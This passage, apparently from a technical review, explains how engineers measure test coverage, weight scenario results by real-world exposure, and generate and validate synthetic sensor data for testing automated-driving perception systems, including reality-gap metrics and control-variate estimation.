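Pairwise testing greatly reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values from two different factors appear together in at least one test. Ten factors with four values each form 45 pairs of factors, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720. One test covers 45 of these combinations, so at least 720/45 = 16 tests are needed. In practice, engineers need a few dozen because some combinations are repeated across tests.

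Pairwise tests find a fault that depends on two factors, such as dark clothing in heavy rain, if the fault appears whenever the two occur together. They can miss a fault that also needs a third factor, such as dusk. Ten factors with four values each form 120 groups of three, and each group has 64 combinations, for a total of 7,680. Thirty tests cover at most 30 × 120 = 3,600 of these, so more than half are untested. Covering all three-way combinations takes at least 64 tests, and covering all four-way combinations takes at least 256.

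Even a covered combination may be tested only once. If the detector misses 20 per cent of pedestrians in dark clothing in heavy rain, it passes a single test of that combination 80 per cent of the time. Engineers also choose the four values of each factor, and a detector that works at 4 and 20 mm/h of rain could still fail at 12 mm/h. Some combinations, such as low sun at midnight, are impossible, so engineers have to exclude them before counting combinations.

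Coverage depends on what testers count, and de Gelder and colleagues found no single measure that suits every purpose. ODD coverage is the share of listed operating conditions that appear in the tests, so it would show that a campaign contained no rain. But if there are ten factors with four values each, and testers count each value separately, four tests can include every value. Coverage is then 100 per cent after only four of about a million combinations.

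Parameter coverage measures how much of each parameter range in a logical scenario, or of the space formed by all the ranges together, the tests have reached. It would show a gap between 25 and 40 m. But it weights every part of the space equally, so a large gap where the pedestrian has already crossed counts more than a small gap where detection prevents a collision.

Neuron coverage, proposed in 2017, is the share of a network's neurons, the small units that calculate its intermediate results, that at least one test activates. The idea comes from conventional software testing, where a line of code that no test has run could contain an undiscovered fault. The analogy is weak because a neuron has no separate function that a test could check. The same neuron may respond to the edge of a van, a lamp post and a pedestrian. Neuron coverage also doesn't measure whether the network's answers are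 correct, so a test set can activate every neuron while the detector gives the wrong answer on every image.

In 2020, Harel-Canada and colleagues reported experiments in which test sets built to increase neuron coverage exposed fewer defects and contained less natural-looking images. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a perception component has been tested enough. ODD and parameter coverage do not measure safety either, but engineers can use them to decide which situations to test next.

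### How engineers choose among the scenarios

A large database may contain far more scenarios than a team can run. To help teams choose, ISO 34505, *Scenario evaluation and test case generation* (ISO, 2025), describes how to judge scenarios by their frequency, criticality and complexity, and how to turn them into test cases with an objective, inputs, steps, a test platform and an expected result. The standard applies to systems that do the whole driving task in their ODD, including those that may ask a person to take over.

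The review by de Gelder and colleagues, led by the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes how such measures fit into the procedure of SUNRISE, a European research project. Engineers take scenarios from several databases, set their parameters, and assign each test to a simulator, a test track or a rig with real hardware. If the coverage is insufficient, they select more scenarios. Once the system is on the road, monitoring is used to check whether the assumed frequencies were right.

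De Gelder and colleagues point out that highly critical scenarios are usually rare, so a test set selected for criticality does not represent ordinary driving. Selecting critical scenarios is sensible for finding faults, but it makes the pass rate hard to interpret.

### From a passed catalogue to a failure rate

If a car passes 276 of 300 tests of the van scene, its failure rate in the catalogue is 8 per cent, but this number depends on the choice of tests. If the team adds 700 easy tests and the car passes them all, the rate falls to 2.4 per cent without any change to the detector. Passing all 300 original tests would show that the car handled those cases, but not how often it will miss a pedestrian on the road.

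The usual reply is to weight scenarios in the same way as the ODD cells earlier, but by exposure, the number of encounters per hour in real driving:

missed encounters per hour = λ₁p₁ + λ₂p₂ + λ₃p₃ + …

Here λᵢ is the exposure of scenario i, and pᵢ is its miss probability, averaged over the real distribution of its parameters. In the invented example below, the van scene occurs once in 1,000 hours, and the catalogue has equal numbers of tests in light, moderate and heavy rain.

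| Rain | Tests | Misses | Share of real encounters | Share × miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
| Moderate | 100 | 4 | 18% | 0.72% |
| Heavy | 100 | 20 | 2% | 0.40% |
| **Total** | 300 | 24 (8%) | 100% | 1.12% |

The weighted miss rate is 1.12 per cent, which gives about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ missed encounters per hour in this scene. Adding easy tests would no longer artificially lower the estimate, because the weights come from road data.

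The statistical uncertainty is still large. With no misses in 100 random tests, the miss probability in light rain could be as high as 3 per cent, which would contribute 2.4 per cent to the total, more than twice the whole estimate. As with the ODD cells, the tests in each row must also be typical of real encounters. They are not typical if the team chose mostly dark coats because those are hard to detect.

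Exposure is hard to measure for the rare scenes that matter. De Gelder and colleagues mention a dataset of 6,000 km of driving on public roads. At an average of 30 km/h, that is 200 hours, in which a scene that occurs once per 1,000 hours will probably not appear. By the rule of three, its absence would be compatible with a frequency of up to 0.015 per hour, fifteen times the assumed value. Engineers can estimate how often each part of a scene occurs, such as pedestrians emerging from behind vans or rain at dusk, but multiplying these estimates assumes that the events are independent. They may not be, since people may walk less in the rain, or walk faster.

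Methods that estimate the distribution of scenario parameters without assuming a particular shape need much more data as the number of parameters grows, so researchers often treat the parameters as independent. Some also use the distribution to exclude extreme values that they do not consider reasonably foreseeable. If the range for each of ten independent parameters contains 99 per cent of cases, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent, of real encounters have at least one value outside its range.

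The lidar study by Expósito Jiménez and colleagues shows how much a risk estimate can depend on the exposure values. For several limits of visibility, they calculated risk by multiplying exposure, collision rate and severity of injury. In their simulations, the car collided in 66 per cent of runs when it could see 30 m, and in every run at 20 and 15 m. The exposures for these three levels were 0.050, 0.018 and 0.0067. These values match e⁻ᵏ for levels k = 3, 4 and 5, which suggests that they come from an assumed curve rather than a count of foggy hours. If the exposure halved from one level to the next instead, the value for 15 m would be 0.031, and the calculated risk at that level would be 4.6 times as high. Each exposure value is the probability of that visibility level or a worse one, so adding the risks for the three levels would count the worst level three times.

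Exposure weighting therefore turns test results into a rate, but the rate can be no more accurate than the traffic data used to calculate it. It also covers only the scenarios in the catalogue. If these make up 99.9 per cent of pedestrian encounters, misses in the remaining 0.1 per cent could alone push the overall rate above the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter.

ISO 34502 also allows a test objective that does not depend on exposure. The car has to prevent every accident that a model of a competent and careful human driver would prevent. This objective gives a clear result for each concrete scenario, and regulators can apply it to every manufacturer. In the van scene, though, the model driver could not stop in time if the pedestrian emerged 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. A collision there would not count against the system, even if its detector never reported the pedestrian.

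## How synthetic test data are made and what they add

To run the van scene in a simulator, testers need sensor data for a pedestrian in a dark coat, at dusk, in rain, at many distances. They rarely have recordings of all these combinations, but they can produce the missing data in four ways: build a virtual world, edit a real recording, reconstruct a recorded drive in three dimensions, or have a generative model draw the scene. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, count the data as synthetic even when software has learned the scene's appearance from real measurements.

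### Virtual worlds

In a simulator such as CARLA, an open-source program built on a video game engine, testers start with 3D models of a street, a van and a pedestrian. They assign a material to each surface, add the sun, street lamps and rain, and place a virtual camera on a simulated car. The engine then calculates how much light of each colour reaches each pixel. Fast rendering methods approximate shadows and reflections, while ray tracing follows individual light paths and takes longer. A sensor model then adds the effects of the lens, exposure time and electronic noise.

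For lidar, the software sends out virtual laser beams and calculates the strength of each return. In clear air, the return from a surface that fills the beam is proportional to its reflectivity divided by the square of its distance. A sensor that can detect a surface with 60 per cent reflectivity up to 100 m away can therefore detect one with 10 per cent reflectivity only up to 41 m away. A simulator that gives every coat the same reflectivity will get the detection range of dark coats wrong.

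Errors in synthetic data can come from the sensor model or from the simulated world. A simulator has a limited stock of people, vehicles and textures, and some are poorly modelled. Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, wanted to test whether a system could tell which indicator was flashing on a vehicle ahead. They had to use a particular truck because most vehicles in the CARLA simulator have indicators too small to see at a distance.

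### Edited recordings

An edited recording keeps the real street and changes part of it. To add fog, software needs the original image and the distance d to the surface in each pixel. It then mixes the original colour J with the colour of the fog, A:

new colour = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

Synthetic fog can be added to a clear-weather image with a formula that reduces an object's contrast according to its distance, which is taken from a depth map. The attenuation coefficient β sets how quickly contrast falls with distance, and it is higher in denser fog. At β = 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 m, a pedestrian keeps 74 per cent of their contrast at 10 m and 41 per cent at 30 m. If the depth map wrongly places the pedestrian at 60 m instead of 30 m, only 17 per cent remains and the test is too hard. The formula also leaves the sharp shadows of a sunny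 day in place and does not add the glow around headlights.

*A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) adds fog of several densities to real drone images in this depth-dependent way. It notes that drone researchers mostly use synthetic fog as a disturbance for training or testing rather than as a rigorously validated weather model. Such tests can show that a detector gets worse as contrast falls, but a given fog density setting may not match any real visibility.

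Testers can also insert objects into images. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) placed four to eight rendered figures, drawn from 20 3D models, on each of its background images to show pedestrians in dangerous situations. A figure's size has to match its position. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a child 1.2 m tall is 60 pixels high at 20 m and 40 pixels high at 30 m. If the software draws a 40-pixel child with its feet at the 20 m mark, the child appears to be only 80 cm tall. The figure also needs the right light and shadow, and a van in front of it has to hide it.

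### Reconstructing a recorded drive

Neural reconstruction fits a 3D model of a street to the camera images from one drive, the car's position at each moment and often lidar data. The model may be a neural network that gives the colour and density at every point in space, or a cloud of millions of soft coloured blobs. Software adjusts it until views from the recorded positions match the recorded images. Other cars and pedestrians usually get their own models so that testers can move them. The result looks like the real street, and testers can render what the camera would have seen if the car had braked earlier or driven further to the left. They can therefore run a closed-loop test from a fixed recording.

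The quality falls as the virtual camera leaves the recorded path. A camera that drives straight ahead provides little information about the exact depth of objects near its direction of travel. Suppose the model places a pedestrian at 22 m who was really at 20 m. From the original path, the images may still match. With the same focal length of 1,000 pixels, moving the camera sideways by s metres puts the pedestrian

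1,000 × s × (1/20 − 1/22) ≈ 4.5 × s

pixels away from the correct position. That is about 2 pixels for half a metre, but 16 pixels for a lane change of 3.5 m, when the pedestrian is perhaps 25 pixels wide. The far side of the van, which the camera never saw, is a guess. Developers can check the original path by withholding some frames and comparing them with rendered ones, but they can check the next lane only if another camera drove there.

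Changes in lighting cause further errors because the recorded images already contain the shadows present when they were taken. *OPONeRF* (2024) tested neural renderers on simple simulated scenes in which the lighting and the position of an object changed after the model had been fitted. An earlier renderer, NeuRay, produced false shading around moving and static objects. *OPONeRF*'s own method preserved the lighting better, but it was tested here on small scenes rather than streets.

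### Generative models

Developers train generative world models on large numbers of recordings. Testers then give the model a text prompt, a layout with a box for each road user, or the first frames of a video. Many of these models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes a little of it in each step, guided by the prompt or layout, until an image or a lidar scan remains. Because the models don't need a 3D street to start from, testers can request unusual scenes, such as a horse on a motorway, without building a 3D model of each object.

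This freedom makes the output harder to control. Because no explicit scene defines the objects and their positions, a pedestrian may change height between frames or appear in different coats in images from two cameras on the same car. The output may also leave out part of what was requested. Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, chose a flight simulator over generative models because generative models need a lot of real data and do not produce labels automatically. A layout given to the model can serve as the label, but only if the generated image matches it.

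*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Van Breugel and colleagues in which generated test samples improved estimates of a model's performance on groups with few real examples. How much such samples help with rare street scenes depends on whether the generator has learned from enough real examples of those scenes.

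### What synthetic data add to a test

In a virtual world, labels come from the scene description, so the software can give the position of every pedestrian, including those behind a van, and the exact distance to each. This information is often missing from real recordings. *LARD* (2023), a collection of runway images, gives the distance to the runway for its synthetic images but only the time left until landing for its real landing videos.

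Simulated near-collisions, including those involving aircraft, put nobody at risk. In *PASS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of runway approaches partly because flight crews cannot freely introduce sensor faults and bad visibility during a real approach.

Testers can also repeat a synthetic scene exactly. If the old version of a detector misses 12 images that the new one gets right, and the new one misses 2 that the old one gets right, the difference cannot come from different weather or different pedestrians. This comparison is straightforward with fixed images but needs more care in closed-loop runs. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that some simulators produce different outcomes when testers repeat the same run.

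The main benefit of synthetic data is that testers can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. On real roads, the number of pedestrians, their clothing and their behaviour all differ between day and night, as does the light, so a higher miss rate at night could have several causes.

### One pedestrian at twenty distances

Suppose testers render a pedestrian on a virtual street at each of twenty distances, from 5 to 100 m in steps of 5 m, and at five light levels, giving 100 images. The results below are invented, and the last column is calculated from the stopping formula with a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 6 m/s².

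| Light on the road | Detected at every distance up to | Highest speed from which the car can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 lux | 90 m | 112 km/h |
| 1,000 lux | 85 m | 109 km/h |
| 100 lux | 65 m | 94 km/h |
| 10 lux | 35 m | 68 km/h |
| 1 lux | 15 m | 42 km/h |

If the earlier requirement to report pedestrians before 30 m also applied at night, the detector would meet it at 10 lux with 5 m to spare and fail it at 1 lux. The engineers can now render more images between 1 and 10 lux to find the light level at which it starts to fail.

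Holding everything else fixed is harder than it appears. Moving the pedestrian back changes the background behind them and may take them out of a lamp's light. In the dark, a real camera also uses a longer exposure and amplifies the signal more, which adds blur and noise. If the virtual camera keeps its daytime settings, the image only gets darker, and the 15 m in the table applies to a camera that would not be used in practice.

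The table also covers only one pedestrian on one street. Testing 50 pairings of pedestrian and street would take 5,000 images, 50 for each combination of distance and light level. Even if the detector found the pedestrian in all 50 images for one combination, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 6 per cent on its miss rate under those conditions. That bound would apply only to the kinds of pedestrians and streets in the simulator.

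Testing all 100 combinations of distance and light takes more images than varying distance at one light level and then light at one distance, which would take 24. But the smaller design misses interactions between the factors. *The Power of Light* (2026) found a strong interaction between light and background in the synthetic images used to train detectors of industrial parts. For one small part, low light and a factory background together gave a detection rate of only 11.3 per cent, though neither was harmful by itself. Low light with an empty background gave rates of 65.5 and 71.3 per cent, and brighter light with the same factory background and camera gave between 72.5 and 78.5 per cent.

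### A street experiment and a runway experiment

Theodoridis and colleagues ran the distance part of this experiment in CARLA. They chose a map, time of day, weather and car position at random, and placed a pedestrian crossing the road ahead. After taking an image, they replaced the pedestrian with one at another distance. They repeated this for 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 m, until they had 180 images at each distance from scenes on ten maps. They also added 180 images without a pedestrian. Without these, a system that always reports a pedestrian would get a perfect score.

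The comparison set consisted of real nuScenes images with exactly one fully visible person. These were unevenly spread across distances, with 660 images near 30 m and only 31 near 5 m. The people's positions were not controlled, so background and light varied along with distance.

The images test vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about a picture. In *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025), the same group reports that the best small model answered about 60 per cent of questions correctly on average, compared with about 85 per cent for a small group of people. Some questions are about walking direction or traffic lights, so the model's 40 per cent of wrong answers is not a miss rate for pedestrians.

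In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural runway detector on images from the flight simulator X-Plane. They varied the angle of descent (1 to 7°) and the distance to the runway (0.1 to 4 nautical miles) together. They used an adaptive search to choose the images, mainly at angles and distances where failures were predicted or the predictions were uncertain.

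The detector missed the runway in 571 of 999 images (57 per cent). This rate is high because the algorithm searched for failures, and many of the images showed approaches that pilots rarely fly. Moss and colleagues therefore weighted the results by an assumed operational profile, in which most approaches are close to 3° and shorter distances are more likely. This gave an estimated miss probability of 0.58 per cent. They stress that this value depends heavily on the assumed profile, which flight data could improve.

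The estimate is for a single image, so it does not give the probability of missing the runway throughout an approach. It also leaves out variation in roll angle, weather, time of day and airport, which Moss and colleagues suggest adding. They propose flying a selection of the safe approaches and comparing the detector's outputs with its outputs in the simulator. Without that check, the map of failures is best used to decide what to test in flight.

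### Training on synthetic images and testing on them

Most research on synthetic images concerns training, and Hofmeijer and colleagues find that their use for testing is much less explored. A good result in training does not show that the images are suitable for testing. Chigot and colleagues trained the same type of runway detector on different sets of images and tested each version on 200 daytime and 200 night-time real photographs from eight airports that appeared in none of the training sets. The real training set had 1,000 daytime images, and the simulated one had 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night-time images from X-Plane. The table gives average precision in per cent, averaged over a range of thresholds for box overlap, from lenient to strict.

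| Training images | Real day images | Real night images |
|---|---|---|
| Real, day only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated, day and night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both | 66.8 | 43.4 |

The simulated images greatly improved detection at night. Some of the gain may come from the greater variety of airports, 199 instead of 19. The study doesn't rule this out, because it gives no night result for a detector trained only on simulated daytime images. Whatever its cause, the gain is credible because Chigot and colleagues tested the detector on real photographs. Testing on simulated night images would have shown only how well it finds simulated runways at night.

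Training images do not have to look real. Developers often give objects random colours, textures and lighting so that the network learns to ignore them. Hofmeijer and colleagues cite several studies in which more variety improved detection on real images more than greater realism did. An image of a purple pedestrian under green light can be useful for training, but a detector's failure on it is little evidence of how the detector will perform on the road. Developers can also detect poor training images from a low score in a later test on real data, but they may not question a high score from a poor test set.

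### When training and test images share a generator

If the same generator produces both the training and test sets, the detector can score well by learning the generator's peculiarities. Suppose the software leaves a slightly sharp edge around every inserted pedestrian. A detector that learns to look for that edge will find nearly all the pedestrians in a test set with the same flaw, even though real pedestrians have no such edge.

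In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of generator affects runway detection. They rendered the same approaches with Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, X-Plane and Microsoft's Flight Simulator. After removing faulty images, they had about 110,000 left. They trained five detectors on one source each, five on all sources but one, and one on all five, and tested them on airports excluded from training.

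The detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on X-Plane images of the new airports but poorly on images from the other four sources. Separating the training and test airports had therefore prevented the detector from memorising runways, but it had still adapted to how X-Plane draws them. A developer with only X-Plane would have seen only the good result. The detector trained on all five sources had the best average score.

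It is sensible to keep one generator for testing only, provided it differs from those used for training. Detectors trained on ArcGIS images did reasonably well on Bing Maps images, and vice versa, probably because both tools drape flat satellite photographs over the terrain. Images from one are therefore a weak test of a detector trained on the other. All the test images in this comparison were synthetic, so even the detector trained on all five sources may have learned features that the tools' images share but real camera images lack.

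A generative model can share gaps as well as flaws with the detector it is used to test. If a company trains its detector and its world model on the same recordings, and these contain few people with umbrellas, the detector may miss such people and the world model may rarely generate them.

### When the label does not match the image

Simulator labels can be wrong too. Bougacha and colleagues found that the same coordinates marked slightly different places in different tools, and that an error of a few metres at a runway corner made a label unusable. They corrected the corner coordinates separately for each tool. If the label for a 45 m wide runway is shifted sideways by 3 m, its box still has an IoU of about 0.88 with the correct one, so the error would have little effect on a detection test. But an aircraft position calculated from the corners would be 3 m off. Theodoridis and colleagues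 checked all their CARLA images by hand and removed those in which the object had failed to appear, was hidden by a hill, or had rendering faults.

Engineers can find and repair the causes of these faults. Generative models pose a harder problem because they can alter a labelled object while testers assume its label is still correct. Zhu and colleagues point out that generated images can look realistic overall and still not match the conditions they are supposed to show. For example, a tester might use a model to convert a real daytime image, with a pedestrian labelled at 40 m, into a night scene. The model may turn the small figure into a lamp post, but the label would still be "pedestrian".

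A detector that correctly reports nobody then appears to miss a pedestrian. Reviewers can correct this by checking every miss, as with false labels in recorded data, but that does not reveal false successes. The model may turn a half-hidden child in a dark coat into a clearly visible child in a light one. The detector finds the child, and because the box and class are still right, the test records a success in a condition that the image does not show. Reviewers therefore also have to check a random sample of the successes, and finding no faults in 300 images shows only that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. Using a second detector to discard images without a recognisable pedestrian takes less work, but it also discards images of pedestrians who are hard to recognise, which the test needs most.

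When a generative model turns a daytime image into a night scene, testers can protect the pedestrian's label from errors by letting the model change only the background. The pedestrian then still has afternoon lighting, which doesn't match the night scene.

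## Whether synthetic results hold for real sensors

A simulator can mislead testers in two ways. In the van scene, a detector may find the rendered pedestrian in every run but miss a real person in the same coat, rain and light. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this false confidence. It occurs when the simulator is easier than reality, and it can leave a dangerous fault in a car on the road. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which the system fails in simulation but passes the corresponding real test, for instance because the simulator draws wet coats too dark. Engineers then waste time investigating the failure.

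To count both errors, testers need to run the same software on the same scene twice, once in the real world and once in simulation. In a hypothetical example, a team completes 1,000 such pairs of runs, using a dummy on a test track for the real ones.

| | Real test passed | Real test failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated test passed** | 940 | 12 (false confidence) |
| **Simulated test failed** | 30 (false alarms) | 18 |

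The verdicts agree in 95.8 per cent of the pairs, but a simulator that passed every run would agree in 97 per cent. The simulator misses 12 of the 30 real failures, or 40 per cent, even though its failure rate of 4.8 per cent is higher than the real rate of 3 per cent. Because there are so few failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share missed is wide, from about 23 to 59 per cent.

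Few teams can afford this many paired track tests, so most researchers use data that is easier to collect. They compare images, the network's internal features, its outputs, the safety consequences, or the parts of the image the network relied on.

### Comparing images

If a synthetic image has an exact real counterpart, testers can compare the two directly. The mean absolute error is the average difference between corresponding pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small patches and equals 1 for identical images.

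Both scores are averages over the whole image, so small objects barely affect them. A child 20 pixels wide and 60 pixels high covers about 0.25% of a KITTI image. If a simulator left the child out, changing those pixels by 0.3 on average, the mean absolute error would rise by less than 0.001.

Most synthetic images have no exact counterpart, so testers have to compare whole collections. Yao, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Style-Based Profiling Framework for Quantifying the Synthetic-to-Real Gap*, propose a score for visual style that ignores what the images show. They pass each image through the first layers of an image-recognition network, which produce a stack of maps. Each map F records where a simple pattern, such as an edge or a texture, occurs. For every pair of maps i and j, they calculate

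G_ij = Σ over positions of F_i × F_j

These sums record which patterns occur together but not where, so they describe the look of an image better than its content. A second network compresses them to 64 numbers. It learns to place images from all the real datasets close together and images from each synthetic dataset far from them. The score is the distance between the average of a synthetic dataset and the average of the real ones.

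Yao and colleagues tested the score on KITTI, Virtual KITTI (a computer-generated copy of some KITTI drives), and Virtual KITTI 2 (a later version with better graphics). The table compares the score with NIMA, an existing score for general image quality.

| Dataset | NIMA (higher is better) | Style distance (lower is closer to real) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI (real) | 3.73 | 0.102 |
| Virtual KITTI | 4.56 | 0.305 |
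| Virtual KITTI 2 | 4.56 | 0.274 |

NIMA scores both synthetic datasets higher than the real photographs, because a clean image can be attractive without being realistic. The style distance ranks the datasets in the expected order. Its success on KITTI is not surprising, since it was trained on other images from the same three datasets. The nuScenes result is stronger evidence, because nuScenes is a real dataset that was not used in training and its distance was only 0.143. The order of the two synthetic datasets is weak evidence, because a random score would order them correctly half the time.

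The comparison did not involve a detector, so testers cannot use the score to determine whether a particular detector will behave differently on the synthetic images. Yao and colleagues instead recommend using it to choose rendering settings before generating a large dataset.

### Comparing features and outputs

Two images that look alike to a person can cause different responses in a network. Testers can find such differences by running both images through the perception component and comparing the features, which are the intermediate values it calculates on the way to its output. One measure for this comparison is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the two lists of values are proportional.

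Comparing synthetic and real data using features from the component under test makes the comparison specific to that component. The widely used Fréchet inception distance (FID) lacks this advantage because it takes its features from a separate network trained to recognise everyday objects.

How much a detector's features differ between real and rendered images does not reliably indicate the effect on safety. A large difference may leave the detections unchanged, while a small one may lower a pedestrian's score from 0.52 in the real image to 0.48 in the rendered one. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would then detect the pedestrian only in the real image.

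Testers can avoid this problem by comparing outputs directly. For a detector, they can count the objects it finds in only one image of a pair. For a network that marks the drivable road, they can calculate the IoU of the two marked areas. Like a metamorphic test, this comparison needs no labels but measures agreement, not correctness.

Without paired real and synthetic data, testers often compare a detector's average precision on a real test set with that on a synthetic one. The scores can be equal even when the errors differ. A detector might find 90 per cent of people in both sets but miss mostly children in the real one and mostly cyclists in the synthetic one.

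### Comparing safety consequences

The most relevant comparison for a tester uses the result of the whole run, such as the closest distance to another road user, a collision or a pass/fail verdict. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that better images may not change the vehicle's behaviour, while a small timing error can change the verdict if the car only just stops in time. At 50 km/h, an extra delay of 0.1 s moves the stopping point by 1.4 m.

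Their 2026 mapping of research on the reality gap shows that researchers rarely follow an error this far. They selected 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 from 4,195 search results. Of these, 179 (76 per cent) try to reduce the gap, and the other 56 only measure it. Among the 103 that only try to reduce it, 15 contain no real evaluation of whether the attempt worked. The table shows what the 235 studies measured, and a study can appear in more than one row.

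| Family of metrics | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception output | 107 |
| Driving behaviour or path | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Only 61 studies report metrics from at least two of these families, and only three use all four. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the 61 also checked whether a difference in the sensor data changed the vehicle's behaviour and then the verdict.

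The mapping therefore gives no figure for how often simulated and physical verdicts agree. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks of paired runs that report all four cells of a table like the one above, with separate results for routine scenes and scenes close to the pass/fail limit. Manufacturers may have such data, but the mapping excludes industrial reports without verifiable peer review.

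It also covers sensors unevenly, with 56 studies on camera perception alone, 23 on lidar and 10 on radar. A good match between synthetic and real camera results does not help a tester whose car relies on radar to detect objects in rain, because cameras and radar have different causes of error.

*Mind the Gap!*, by Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), directly compares the failures of a small physical car with those of its digital twin, a simulated copy of the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite it and one other study for the finding that failures from simulation may recur only partially on the physical platform. They also caution that tests with scaled vehicles alone do not establish how full-size ones behave.

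Repeating simulated failures on a track is a sensible use of expensive track time, but the only simulation errors it reveals are false alarms. In the invented example, a team that repeated only the 48 simulated failures would confirm 18 and dismiss 30. It would miss the 12 cases of false confidence, because the car passed those in simulation. To find any of them, the team also has to repeat a random sample of the passes.

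A second simulator does not solve this problem either, because the two may agree while using the same poor model of wet clothing. A disagreement does show that at least one of them is wrong about that scene.

### Comparing the evidence a network relied on

A network can also give the same output for different reasons. A steering network may rely on lane markings in a real image and on a shadow in its synthetic copy, yet output the same steering angle for both. The test result may not hold once the shadow moves.

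Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, measure this difference with what they call Decisive-Feature Fidelity. It is a distance, so lower values mean a closer match. They calculate it in three steps:

1. A search program changes the pixels of an image as little as possible until the network's output has moved by a set amount. For the steering network, the output is the steering value. For a network that marks areas, it is the average probability that a pixel belongs to the area.
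2. The size of the change at each pixel gives a map M, which is largest where small changes affect the output most. The program makes one map for the real image and one for the synthetic image.
3. Both maps are averaged over a grid of 16 × 16 cells and compared:

distance = (1/256) × Σ over cells of (M_real − M_synthetic)²

A second version of the measure averages each map by type of object, such as road, pole or sky, so engineers can see which types gained or lost influence.

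The experiment used images from KITTI and Virtual KITTI 2, whose virtual camera follows the KITTI camera's path frame by frame. Safaei and colleagues selected 96 matching pairs from three scenes. They trained ten image generators to turn Virtual KITTI 2's maps of object types into images in that dataset's style, which gave ten synthetic versions of each real image. They then ran three perception networks with fixed settings on all the images. One network predicts a steering angle, one marks the drivable area and one marks lane lines.

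If similar outputs meant that a network relied on similar evidence, the distance would fall as output agreement rose, and the rank correlation between the two would be close to −1. The second column of the table shows the actual correlations. For the last column, Safaei and colleagues calculated the distance by a second method on two further scenes and correlated the results of the two methods.

| Network | Output agreement and distance (95% interval) | Agreement between the two methods |
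|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | 0.13 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 (−0.26 to −0.01) | 0.87 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 (−0.19 to 0.02) | 0.11 |

Output agreement is therefore a weak indicator of the distance, and for steering the correlation has the wrong sign. A learned score of visual similarity and the distance between internal features did no better, with correlations no stronger than 0.22 and 0.20.

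Appearance and output scores can also rank generators differently. Three of the ten generators failed visibly, with mean absolute errors of about 0.28, compared with 0.09 for the baseline generator. But one of these three had the best output agreement for both the drivable area (0.58, compared with 0.38 for the baseline) and the lane lines. A team choosing a generator by those outputs alone would have picked one whose images hardly resembled the scenes.

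Weak correlations could mean that the new distance is mostly noise, so Safaei and colleagues tested it on a known case. They retrained one copy of the steering network to read the angle from a small patch in a corner of the image, and another to keep using the road. They set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. The first copy's map was 3.5 times as concentrated on the patch as expected by chance, and its distance from the original network was 2.1 times that of the second copy. The method can therefore detect a large change in what a steering network uses, but a similar test did not work for the other two networks.

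A more serious problem is that the two methods of calculating the distance hardly agree for steering and lane lines, as the last column of the table shows. Part of the weak correlation with output may therefore come from the choice of method. The methods agree well for the drivable area, but there appearance did matter: on the two further scenes, the distance had a rank correlation of −0.41 with SSIM. The claim that appearance is unrelated to the evidence is thus weakest for the network with the most reliable measurement. This network's distance is also only weakly correlated with output agreement, at −0.14 in the main test and −0.05 on the further scenes.

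Safaei and colleagues accept that the distance is not precise enough to rank generators. They restrict their findings to the networks and generators they tested and to single camera images, and they say that a low distance does not prove safety. They also tried to train generators to reduce the distance and found no significant improvement over the baseline.

The method can still be used to select cases for review. In 426 of 2,880 evaluations (14.8 per cent), appearance and output looked good but the evidence differed strongly. Chance alone would give 13.5 per cent, so the rate means little, but engineers can inspect the individual images. The whole calculation took about 50 minutes on one graphics processor.

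### Combining real and simulated runs in one estimate

An imperfect simulator can still reduce the number of real tests if its results rise and fall with the real ones. The method is called control variates. Let F be the result of a real run, such as the closest distance to another vehicle, and G the simulated result for the same scene. The team has n paired runs and simulates k extra scenes without a real run. It estimates the real average as

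estimate = F̄ − β × (Ḡ_paired − Ḡ_extra)

The bars denote averages, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the real average over 100 paired runs is 7.5 m, and the simulated average is 8 m for the same scenes but 9 m for 1,000 additional scenes. The paired scenes were apparently harder than usual, so with β = 0.8 the estimate rises to 7.5 + 0.8 × (9 − 8) = 8.3 m.

If the paired and extra scenes come from the same operational profile, the two simulated averages have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average and the estimate is unbiased for any fixed β. A constant simulator error cancels out, because a simulator that always adds 1 m raises both averages by 1 m. But if the team picks easier scenes for the extra simulations, the estimate is too high.

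The variance of the estimate has one part from the paired runs and one from the extra runs:

variance = (σ_F² − 2βC + β²σ_G²) / n + β²σ_G² / k

Here σ_F² and σ_G² are the variances of single real and simulated results, and C is their covariance. Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best value:

β = k/(n + k) × C/σ_G²

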